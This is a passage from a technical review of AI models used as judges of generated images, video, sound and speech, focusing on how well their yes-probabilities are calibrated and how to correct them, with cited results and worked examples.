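| Aspect | Sora 2, judge | Sora 2, best other metric | Veo 3, judge | Best other metric, Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound matches prompt | 0.345 | 0.165 | 0.259 | 0.294 |
| Video matches prompt | 0.148 | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.107 |
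| Sound, video and prompt agree | 0.151 | 0.090 | 0.223 | 0.280 |
| Sound matches video | 0.121 | 0.209 | 0.160 | 0.316 |
| Sound and video are in time | 0.156 | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Video quality | 0.021 | 0.081 | −0.042 | 0.087 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the judge is strong on meaning but weak on timing and fine visual detail. Their results clearly show the weakness, but they show the strength only on Sora 2's clips. On Veo 3's clips, another metric had a higher correlation than the judge in every row of the table.

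Ties probably account for some of the low figures. The judge gave Sora 2's clips an average of 4.82 for how well the video matched the prompt. Ratings were whole numbers up to 5, so at least four in five clips got the top rating. Human ratings averaged 4.73, which left little variation to predict. Reading the probabilities of the five ratings might have separated some of the tied clips, but Liang and colleagues tested only the written number.

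The judge was also stricter than people on one criterion and more lenient on another. For Sora 2, it scored the match between sound and prompt at about 2.5, where people gave 3.8, and synchronisation at 4.4, where people gave 3.4. Many of the prompts don't mention sound, so a judge has to decide whether added music or narration counts as a mismatch. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference in synchronisation scores to the small number of frames the model receives per second, though giving it more frames did not consistently help.

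A judge that sees the picture may also neglect the sound. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, swapped the soundtracks of half of 500 video clips and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to describe what it saw and heard. Its accuracy in describing the sound was 60% when sound and picture matched and 23% when they did not. Words such as "keyboard" or "engine" could still be recovered from the model's internal representation of the sound, but the later layers relied mainly on the picture. Swapped soundtracks are an extreme case, but if the prompt asks for a barking dog and the video shows a silent one, a judge with this bias could still report a bark. It therefore seems safer to check the sound against the prompt without the video.

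Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2AV-Compass*, split the judging into smaller questions. They turn each of 500 detailed prompts into a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro must explain its reasons before giving a score on a five-point scale. It rates the realism of the sound and the video separately. To test the judge, five people rated 250 clips from five generators. The table shows the average distance in points between the judge's scores and theirs, so lower is better.

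| Aspect | Between two people | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound follows prompt | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.89 |
| Video follows prompt | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Realism of sound | 1.04 | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.68 |
| Realism of video | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.40 | 1.30 |

Cao and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's distance from the average human rating with the distance between individual people's ratings. This favours Gemini, because a judge's distance from the average can never exceed its mean distance from the individuals. By this comparison, Gemini looks almost as close to people as they are to each other, except on realistic sound.

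Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked the five generators in the same order as people did. This was not a hard test, because people preferred the best generator in 89% of its comparisons and the worst in 2%. When the judge scored real videos against checklists, it gave their sound effects only 83.5 out of 100, while most visual aspects got over 90. It may therefore report some errors in generated sound that aren't there.

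### Speech and music

Judging speech often means judging how something is said. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-Audio compare two recordings and write its answer. With a basic instruction, it was right 46% of the time about whether two pronunciations of a word matched, and 47% of the time about which of two recordings of the same speaker was faster. Guessing would give 50%. Joining the two recordings into one audio file raised accuracy on pronunciation to 66%, close to people's 69.5%. Speed remained difficult, and in 49% of pairs the model said that whichever recording came second was faster, in both orders.

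Ranking whole systems worked much better. Three Gemini 2.5 Flash judges voted on pairs of spoken responses from 13 systems. One judged content, one speech quality and one the manner of speaking. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with people's. Manakul and colleagues also found that judges favoured longer responses when people had rated two as equal, but this did little harm to the ranking because it didn't benefit any system in particular.

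These are all written verdicts, and there seems to be little evidence on how well yes-probabilities work for speech. The same is true of music, which Kuan and colleagues say they have yet to study properly. Good results on detecting which sounds a clip contains, such as barking dogs or car engines, may not carry over to judging whether a voice sounds sarcastic or a guitar sounds warm.

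## Are the probabilities calibrated?

Almost none of the evidence so far shows that yes-probabilities are calibrated. If they were, the correct answer would be yes for, say, 80% of the outputs that score 0.8. Spearman correlation, pairwise accuracy and AUROC test only whether a score ranks outputs as people would or separates matching outputs from non-matching ones.

Suppose a judge scores thirty images, in three groups of ten, and someone then squares every score:

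| Images | Score | Score squared | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The images are in the same order in both columns, so the AUROC is 0.82 for both. The original scores are perfectly calibrated, but the squared scores are not: images with a squared score of 0.36 match 60% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would now reject the middle group.

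The usual validation of a judge could not detect this kind of damage to its scores. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), for example, had five people answer yes/no questions about 800 generated images and compared the majority answer with the judges' answers. The best judges agreed with the majority about 85% of the time and had Spearman correlations of up to 0.86. These are good results, but they measure agreement on verdicts and order, not calibration. The word "calibrate" can also mislead. *DPC-VQA* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) "calibrates" a model's video quality scores to human ratings but measures success only by correlation.

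### Measures of calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration directly. To draw one, researchers sort the outputs into bins by score, often ten of them, and plot the share of matching outputs in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

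ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share that match − average score|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. For the thirty images, they come out as follows:

| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
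| Original | 0.82 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Squared | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.57 for every image | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the judge gives every image the same probability, 17/30, which is the overall share of matches. Its ECE is perfect, but its scores don't distinguish any image from another. The Brier score penalises this because it reflects both calibration and separation.

Overall ECE can also hide miscalibration, because overconfidence on some questions can partly cancel underconfidence on others. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a text model that picks from a list of options, on 1,065 synthetic questions. Laya's ECE was 0.073 overall but 0.143 when they calculated it for each type of question and took the average. On questions with eleven or more options, its average confidence was 95% but its accuracy was 72%. On questions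 with three to five options, it was slightly underconfident. Small samples also inflate ECE. In simulations, even a perfectly calibrated model could reach 0.20 on a group of 25 questions.

Many studies calculate ECE from the model's confidence in whichever answer it prefers, which can hide a yes-bias. Suppose a judge gives half the images a yes-probability of 0.8, of which 60% match, and the other half 0.2, of which none match. Both probabilities are 0.2 too high. Yet the judge is 80% confident in each answer, and 80% of its answers are right, so the ECE of its confidence is zero.

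*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) split expected calibration error (ECE) by the correct answer. On yes/no questions about dialogues involving maps, Qwen3-VL-8B had an ECE of 0.094 when the answer was "yes" and 0.403 when it was "no". Such a split exaggerates the difference, because even a calibrated model looks worse on the rarer answer. But when the model answered the same questions without the maps, its ECE was 0.263 for "yes" and 0.235 for "no", so the maps evidently pushed it towards "yes".

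### Majority or share of raters?

When people disagree about an image, a judge's score can't be calibrated to both the share of raters who say yes and the chance that a majority does. Suppose seven people in ten would say that a picture shows "the moon is over the cow", while the rest object that the moon is off to one side. The share is 0.70, but the chance that a majority of five randomly chosen raters says yes is 0.84, and it approaches 1 with more raters. The majority is the natural target for deciding whether an image passes a test, and the share for predicting how many users will be dissatisfied.

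Correcting a model's probabilities with majority labels can make them less calibrated against individual raters' labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using an artificial dataset with a cluster of points that 70% of raters assign to one class and 30% to another. The correction reduced expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against individual raters' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%, because it made the model more certain about points on which people disagreed.

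Matching the share of raters who say yes need not require more ratings. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen rater's answer per item worked as well as the full distribution of answers, so keeping individual answers is better than storing only the majority answer. Asking one person for a percentage is a poor substitute. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites research showing that people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates, and that yes/no questions produce more consistent answers than rating scales.

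### Soft-TIFA and human percentages

GenEval 2 allows a rough check of whether scores are too high or too low on average. Kamath and colleagues compared Soft-TIFA's averages with the percentage of atoms, and of whole prompts, that people judged correct. One annotator labelled each image, so the human figures estimate what a single rater would say. In a pilot study, all three annotators agreed on 91% of items.

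| Generator | People, atoms | Arithmetic mean | People, whole prompts | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3 | 50.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3-medium | 64.5 | 66.3 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
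| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

The arithmetic mean is within two points of the human figure for the six newer generators. It is too high for the weakest generators and slightly too low for the strongest, so it understates the differences between them. The average can also be close despite large errors on some kinds of question. For example, Soft-TIFA scored verbs far lower than people did.

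The geometric mean is too high for every generator, by 13.6 points for Gemini. If both averages cover the same images, the geometric mean's expected calibration error (ECE) on Gemini's images is at least 0.136, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in an average.

Part of the gap comes from the formula. If a prompt has ten atoms and each has a probability of 0.9 of being right, the geometric mean is 0.9. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With three atoms, that chance is 0.73, and the geometric mean is still 0.9. It describes a typical atom, while the chance of getting the whole prompt right is the product of the probabilities:

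chance that all N atoms are right, if independent = (geometric mean)^N

Multiplying the atoms' probabilities can underestimate the chance that all of them are correct, because errors in an image often occur together. If a cow is missing, for example, its colour and position are also marked wrong. The true chance is never higher than the probability of the least certain atom. The geometric mean also penalises one failed atom less in a long prompt, which is probably another reason for the gap.

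The geometric mean still ranks the eight generators almost as people do (Spearman correlation 0.93), but the sizes of the differences between its scores are less reliable. It puts Gemini 10.8 points ahead of Qwen-Image, whereas people put Gemini 4.2 points ahead. With 400 images per generator, that 4.2-point lead could be due to chance.

### Direct measurements

There seem to be few, if any, published measurements of ECE for a plain yes-probability on prompt alignment. The closest is *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o judged which of two generated images was better. The researchers compared its probabilities with human preferences on 14,400 pairs, and tried different wordings of the instructions. In these results they used ten wordings and up to 20 labelled pairs:

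| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random wording | 66.7% | 0.260 | 0.271 |
| Most accurate wording on the labelled pairs | 81.2% | 0.127 | 0.152 |
| Average of all ten wordings | 80.4% | 0.142 | 0.151 |
| Weighted average, fitted to labelled pairs | 82.0% | 0.091 | 0.135 |

With one randomly chosen wording, GPT-4o's Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score from giving every pair a probability of 0.5. Averaging ten wordings, which needs no labels, removed almost half of the calibration error. The weighted average also groups similar images and learns which wordings work best for each group.

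Slyman and colleagues also showed GPT-4o pairs of images that should be equally good, such as pictures of people from different backgrounds in the same occupation. A calibrated judge should be about 50% confident in its choice between them. GPT-4o was 84% confident with one random wording, and the weighted average lowered this to 71%. Some pairs may have differed in quality, so 50% is not exactly right for all of them, but 84% still seems too high.

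More recent open models vary a great deal. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *UniJev*, measured the ECE of several models' answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions about images and video:

| Model | Image accuracy | Image ECE | Video accuracy | Video ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 0.043 | 73.3% | 0.031 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.9% | 0.027 | 74.5% | 0.075 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.0% | 0.053 | 71.5% | 0.084 |
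| Gemma-4-26B | 84.6% | 0.124 | 62.9% | 0.308 |

Gemma had the highest accuracy on images and the worst calibration. On video its average confidence was 0.94, but fewer than two thirds of its answers were right. These are ordinary questions with known answers, so a model that is well calibrated on them may not be on generated media. In *KathaTrace* (2026), which tests generated picture stories, a group of judges had an ECE of 0.081 against majority human answers, but only after calibration.

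Models can also be overconfident when they give ratings. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three models rate written answers about images from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one rating a probability above 0.99 in 83% of cases, but its rating matched the human one in only 32% of all cases. At most 39% of its confident ratings could therefore have matched. Its ratings still had the highest correlation with human ratings of the three models, at 0.46.

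Kumar and colleagues also used about 2,900 human ratings to turn each judge's probabilities into an interval meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. Gemini's intervals averaged 2.85 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. Some of that width comes from noise in the human ratings, since each answer had just one rater. On image captions rated by several people, another judge's intervals were 4.5 times narrower.

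### The effect of later training

Language models first learn to predict the next token, and this training rewards calibration. If a certain word follows 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 0.7. Rewarding correct answers has a different effect. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time, and the model gives it with probability q and the only alternative with probability 1 − q. The expected reward is

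0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q)

This is highest when q is 1, so the model gets the most reward by becoming certain of an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

Early work, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 2022 research by Anthropic, found that language models were well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after later stages. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open text models before and after instruction tuning. On multiple-choice questions, tuning raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added nearly 0.03. They also asked each model whether a given answer was correct and measured the probability of "true", which is similar to a yes-probability. With tuning and the chat format, ECE on this question rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.02 to 0.65 for Gemma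 3 4B.

Instruction tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions in five of eight pairs and better calibrated in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, instruction tuning reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.173 to 0.066.

For multimodal models, the *UniJev* experiments give the clearest evidence. Wang and colleagues first trained a 2-billion-parameter model on labelled answers, then continued training with five reward-based methods. None changed accuracy by more than 1.4 points. Four of them worsened calibration on both images and video, raising ECE on images from 0.060 to between 0.099 and 0.143, even though some included a reward for good probabilities. The fifth, which has a separate calibration step, lowered ECE to 0.025. Overconfidence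 therefore depends on the training method, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to it. The chat-tuned audio model with poor yes-probabilities may be another example of this effect.

Training on human preferences doesn't set the right level either. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one experiment trains the yes-probability directly on pairs of images. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the loss for a pair is

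loss = −ln σ(P(Yes | preferred image) − P(Yes | rejected image))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' probabilities, so raising both by 0.1 doesn't change it. The difference cannot exceed 1, so σ, the sigmoid of that difference, cannot exceed 0.73. If people prefer one image more than 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives that image a probability of 1 and the other 0. The training largely preserved the model's ability to understand images, but the model predicted preferences about 2 points less accurately than a separately trained score. Su and colleagues describe the training as calibrating the model's uncertainty, but they measured only how often the model picked the right image or caption.

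Reasoning before answering can also make token probabilities too extreme. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that calibration was worse with reasoning in most of its tests of vision-language models. On visual maths problems, reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of InternVL3's answer probabilities from 0.047 to 0.200. Confidence measured by how often repeated answers agreed became better calibrated, but this method requires running the model several times.

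### Correcting the scores

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds L by a number T:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−L/T))

Scores move towards 0.5 when the temperature T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the best temperatures for general-purpose models judging harmful text ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A score of 0.99 would become 0.85 at a temperature of 2.7 and 0.62 at 9.0. Fitting one temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

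A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so this method can't remove a yes-bias. Platt scaling can, because it also shifts the log-odds:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × L + b)))

If a bias adds 1.5 to every log-odds, the correction a × log-odds + b removes it when a is 1 and b is −1.5. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of a match. Suppose four equal-sized groups of images, ordered from lowest to highest score, match 10%, 40%, 30% and 80% of the time. Isotonic regression merges the two middle groups and assigns both a probability of 35%. It can fit any rising curve, but *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns that it tends to overfit small datasets.

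Khan and Misri tested how many labelled examples calibration methods need. Temperature scaling worked well with about 10 for each type of question, Platt scaling needed about 20 and isotonic regression about 80. With 320, Platt scaling was best. These numbers are probably too low for generated media, because a language model supplied both the questions and the labels.

Corrections also need testing on new kinds of data. A separate temperature for each question type reduced the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073 on held-out questions, but only to 0.099 when a whole dataset was held out. One temperature for all types raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because some types needed more extreme probabilities and others less extreme ones. Image judges might similarly need different corrections for prompts with counting and prompts with negation.

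Anyone who only needs to accept or reject images can instead use a set of human-labelled images to choose a threshold, such as the lowest one at which 90% of accepted images match. The true rate is still uncertain after this. If 90 of 100 accepted images match, it could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. Khan and Misri tested thresholds with a target error rate of 10%. A single threshold on the original scores let the model answer only 7% of questions, while a separate threshold for each question type let it answer 45%. Correcting the scores first and then using a single threshold gave 46%. Most of the benefit therefore came from treating the types separately.

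### What a correction cannot fix

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are strictly increasing corrections, so they keep scores in the same order. If the wrong picture scores 0.9 and the right one 0.8, the wrong picture stays ahead. As Gulati and Wunder point out, such corrections never change which outputs are chosen when the number to choose is fixed. Isotonic regression can even lose information, because it can give different scores the same value.

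Calibration can still change the order of averages over many outputs. *TISE* (2021) applied temperature scaling to the classifier behind the Inception Score, an older measure of image quality. After this correction, some generators with bad results no longer ranked high. Reordering individual outputs requires information beyond the score. *DPC-VQA*, for example, learns its correction from features of the video, using human ratings for 20% of each dataset.

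A correction can also stop working when the generator changes, even if the judge scores matching and non-matching images as before. Suppose half of the old generator's images match, and 80% of those that score 0.8 do. A score of 0.8 is then four times as common among matching images as among the others. If 90% of a new generator's images match, the odds that an image with that score matches are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, or 97%. If only 10% match, the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. Anyone who knows the new overall match rate can correct for this by shifting the log-odds, but that rate is often what the judge is supposed to measure.

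The shift works only if matching and non-matching images each keep the same score distribution as before. Benchmark drift breaks this assumption because the judge becomes worse at telling the two groups apart. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of about 0.999 on one set of 2,000 questions but was right 55.6% of the time. On another set, its answers were also all in the top confidence bin, but 91.1% were right. No single correction can fit both sets. The extreme values may partly result from how the study combined token probabilities, as the paper notes.

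*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty for scores used in training. As the model improves, its outputs change, and a correction fitted to earlier outputs no longer applies. Picking the highest-scoring of many outputs also changes the mix of outputs, because even a prompt that the generator almost always gets wrong then contributes a high-scoring image.

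## When is a written verdict the better choice?

A yes-probability comes from a single pass through the model, so the judge can't count or measure anything before it answers. The probability also doesn't identify the error. If the prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, a probability of 0.04 for "Yes" could mean that a die is missing or that the sum is wrong. A judge that writes can list the dice, work through a rubric, use tools such as an object detector, and state which part of the prompt the generator got wrong.

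### Marking the evidence on the image

The best current example of such a judge comes from Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*. Their benchmark has 801 very difficult prompts, including the one with the dice, and each has its own checking program. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first answers easy yes/no questions, such as whether the top faces of the dice are clearly visible. A failed easy question gives the image a score of zero. Most tasks also have hard questions that need evidence from the image:

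1. The system draws boxes around the relevant objects, or lines along them.
2. Gemini checks each mark, for example whether a box really contains a die.
3. If a mark is wrong, the system tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. Ordinary code counts the boxes, adds up the numbers on the dice and decides whether the image passes.

Gemini therefore only has to answer narrow questions about what is in the image, and never has to do the arithmetic.

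Hu, Bell and Zheng had 41 people answer 365 of the questions about images from five generators, with three people per question. The pass/fail verdicts agreed with the majority in 95.3% of cases. On 117 questions that need close inspection, agreement was 68.4% when Gemini answered directly and 91.5% when it worked from marked evidence. These percentages include agreement by chance, which may be considerable, since even the best image generator met every requirement on only 23.9% of tasks. But chance can't easily explain the 23-point gain, because both percentages come from the same questions.

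Hu, Bell and Zheng did not test yes-probabilities, so the experiment doesn't compare them with written verdicts. The two methods could be used together. "Does this box contain a die?" is a yes/no question, and boxes with a middling probability of yes could be checked again.

The method needs about 60 model calls per image. It also drops a task when it can't mark the evidence reliably, which happened more often with weaker generators (the Spearman correlation between a generator's drop rate and its score was −0.92). If many of the dropped images were wrong, the weaker generators' scores are too high.

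### Reasons that don't come from the image

A judge can also write a convincing reason that has little to do with the picture, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that the judge used the picture. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, had models write critiques of 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum and measured how similar these were to people's critiques. The similarity barely changed when the models had only the title and text of the post, so much of it must have come from the text and from a fixed style of critique. Reasons about prompt alignment may depend more on the image, because whether a photograph shows four bicycles is a more specific question than whether it is good.

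Asking a judge for evidence reduces false positives somewhat. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) numbered the sentences of a source text and required a text judge to cite one for each complaint. False positives fell from 3.36 to 2.88. The equivalent evidence would be a box for an image and a timestamp for video or audio.

Wrong reasons matter most when a system acts on them. In another of their experiments, a model revised its answers using reports from a judge that had not received the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas telling the model to revise with no report raised it from 84% to 87%.

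### Reasoning before the answer

The two methods are hard to combine by letting the judge reason first and then reading the probability of "Yes", because the reasoning usually contains the verdict. Once the judge has written "there are five bicycles, so the image does not match", it is almost certain to answer "No", even if it miscounted.

The model's uncertainty has not necessarily gone. It now lies in which line of reasoning the model happens to write. If r stands for one possible line of reasoning, the overall probability of "Yes" is

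P(Yes | image, question) = sum over all r of P(r | image, question) × P(Yes | image, question, r)

Suppose 70% of the possible lines of reasoning end with a probability of 0.99 for "Yes", while the other 30% end with 0.01. The overall probability is 0.70, but any single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01.

*The Cost of Reasoning* tested this explanation on general questions about images, using Qwen3-VL-8B. The experiment replaced every mention of the final answer in the model's reasoning with a mask, then recalculated the probability of that answer. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the probability and whether the answer was correct, for 3,900 questions.

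| Condition | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.375 |
| Reasoning | 0.115 |
| Reasoning, answer masked | 0.378 |
| Reasoning, same number of random tokens masked | 0.161 |

Masking the answer reversed the damage, but masking random tokens had little effect. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the overconfidence either.

Models trained to reason can be especially certain of their answers. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that one such model, Vision-R1, gave nearly deterministic answers after reasoning and much less certain ones when the reasoning was suppressed.

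For prompt alignment, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Ramos and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3.5-27B, kept the questions the same and still read the probabilities. In the table, "Separate questions" means the part of DEPICT that splits up the prompt. The GenAI-Bench figures come from a subset of 600 images and the NegBench figures from a subset of 400 items, so they differ from the full results.

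| Method | Reasoning | Winoground group score | Spearman, GenAI-Bench | NegBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | off | 75.5% | 0.712 | 85.8% |
| VQAScore | on | 78.2% | 0.664 | 84.4% |
| Separate questions | off | 65.7% | 0.659 | 89.7% |
| Separate questions | on | 66.2% | 0.607 | 85.2% |
| DEPICT | off | 74.5% | 0.727 | 88.6% |
| DEPICT | on | 80.0% | 0.677 | 86.1% |

Reasoning helped on Winoground but hurt on the other two benchmarks. Ramos and colleagues attribute the losses to ties, because reasoning pushes many probabilities close to 0 or 1 and GenAI-Bench requires ranking many images. Winoground compares only two captions per image. Without reasoning, VQAScore rejected both captions for 18.5% of images, leaving two low scores that were hard to tell apart. With reasoning, this happened for only 7.4%. Reasoning therefore seems to improve some verdicts but remove the finer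 differences in probability that are useful for ranking. Averaging the probability over several lines of reasoning might keep both benefits, but the experiment did not test this.

Text judges show a similar pattern. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four models rate written answers from 1 to 9, with and without a brief explanation first. Explaining first reduced the average spread (standard deviation) of GPT-4o's rating probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 on one benchmark, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced how often the probability-weighted average rating picked the better answer from 79.3% to 72.7%. Accuracy fell less with the most probable rating, which is the one the model would write, from 72.2% to 69.6%.

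Anyone who wants a yes-probability should therefore turn reasoning off. If the question needs reasoning, the written verdict gives nearly as much information as the probability from the same run, because that probability is nearly 0 or 1.

### Which models provide token probabilities

A written verdict is the only option when a model doesn't return token probabilities. Anyone running an open model can read its full distribution, but some commercial models no longer provide these probabilities. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this is intended and that version 3 models no longer return them. In another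 thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that the feature worked on preview models and then stopped.

OpenAI's models provide token probabilities only in some cases. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, got them from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, but asking for more than one candidate token often caused a server error. If a request returns only the written token's probability, a "No" at 0.90 shows that "Yes" has at most 0.10, but not whether it has 0.09 or 0.0001. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, found that the probabilities disappeared when the request required a fixed output format. Kwon and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.

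Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers an interface for using Claude with code written for OpenAI's models, lists the settings that request token probabilities as ignored. Most unsupported settings cause no error, so the code would run normally but return no probabilities.

Much of this information comes from users' reports, and providers can add or remove access, so it is worth sending a test request to the exact model before designing an evaluation around its probabilities.

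### Repeated sampling

When a service returns only text, one can ask the same question many times and use the share of "Yes" answers as the score. If the true probability is p and the number of independent samples is n, the standard error of that share is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the probability of a "yes" is 0.8, estimating it from 20 sampled answers gives a standard error of √(0.16/20), or about 0.09. Halving the error takes 80 samples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600. An open model gives the same probability exactly in one run.

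An error of 0.09 is large compared with the differences between similar outputs. If two images have true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 and each is sampled 20 times, the worse image will get at least as many "Yes" answers as the better one in about two comparisons out of five. Sampling is even worse at separating images near the ends of the scale, where scores often cluster. An image with a probability of 0.99 gets 20 "Yes" answers out of 20 about 82% of the time, and one with 0.999 does so 98% of the time, so the two usually tie.

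The sampling temperature must also be 1, because this setting divides the log-odds before the model picks a token. At a temperature of 0.5, an answer with a probability of 0.80 appears in about 94% of samples, and at zero every sample gives the same answer. Some services don't let users set the temperature. Ghiasvand and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 offers no sampling controls.

Majority voting over a few samples takes less compute but may add little. When Hu, Bell and Zheng asked each easy question three times instead of once, agreement with people rose from 94.7% to 95.3%, a gain of about one question out of 131.

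Sampling several answers makes more sense when the judge reasons, because each run can follow a different line of reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* measured how often ten answers from Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with the most common one. On visual maths problems, reasoning raised the Spearman correlation between this agreement and correctness from 0.261 to 0.542, while the correlation between the answer's probability and correctness fell from 0.284 to 0.170. But on identifying cat and dog breeds, reasoning lowered the correlation for agreement too, from 0.284 to 0.146.

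An option that takes less computation is to ask the model afterwards whether its answer is correct and read the probability of "yes". On the maths problems, this correlation rose from 0.286 to 0.411 when Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned on request, but it was only 0.174 for a version trained to reason. The method also requires access to token probabilities.

### Asking for a probability in words

The judge can also write a probability, such as "80%". This takes one run, works with any service and can follow any amount of reasoning. But the number is generated text, not a reading of the model's token probabilities, and it tends to fall on the same few values, as other written ratings do.

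There seems to be little or no direct evidence on how well stated probabilities work for judging generated media. The closest evidence is on ratings from 0 to 100, which agreed with people less well than yes-probabilities did in the *UVE* tests of video. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a finer scale did not prevent ties when judging text. GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 17% of pairs with 9 levels and on 20% with 99. A stated probability may still be the most practical score for a closed model, and it can be corrected against human labels like a yes-probability. If twenty labelled images all got "90%", the labels will show how often that figure is right, but the correction can't rank the images.

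### Averaging over rating words

The probability-weighted average rating, which *MSBench* uses for video, falls between a written rating and a yes-probability. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text, also averages over numbers, while Q-Align averages over words for image and video quality. In *DPC-VQA*, Li and colleagues use five words for video quality, from "bad" to "excellent". They apply the softmax only to the logits of these words and give each word a value between 0 and 1 for the average.

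Suppose the values are equally spaced and the model gives these probabilities for two videos:

| Word | Value | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| poor | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| fair | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| good | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| excellent | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

For video A, the average is 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.66. For video B it is 0.77. The written rating would be "good" for both.

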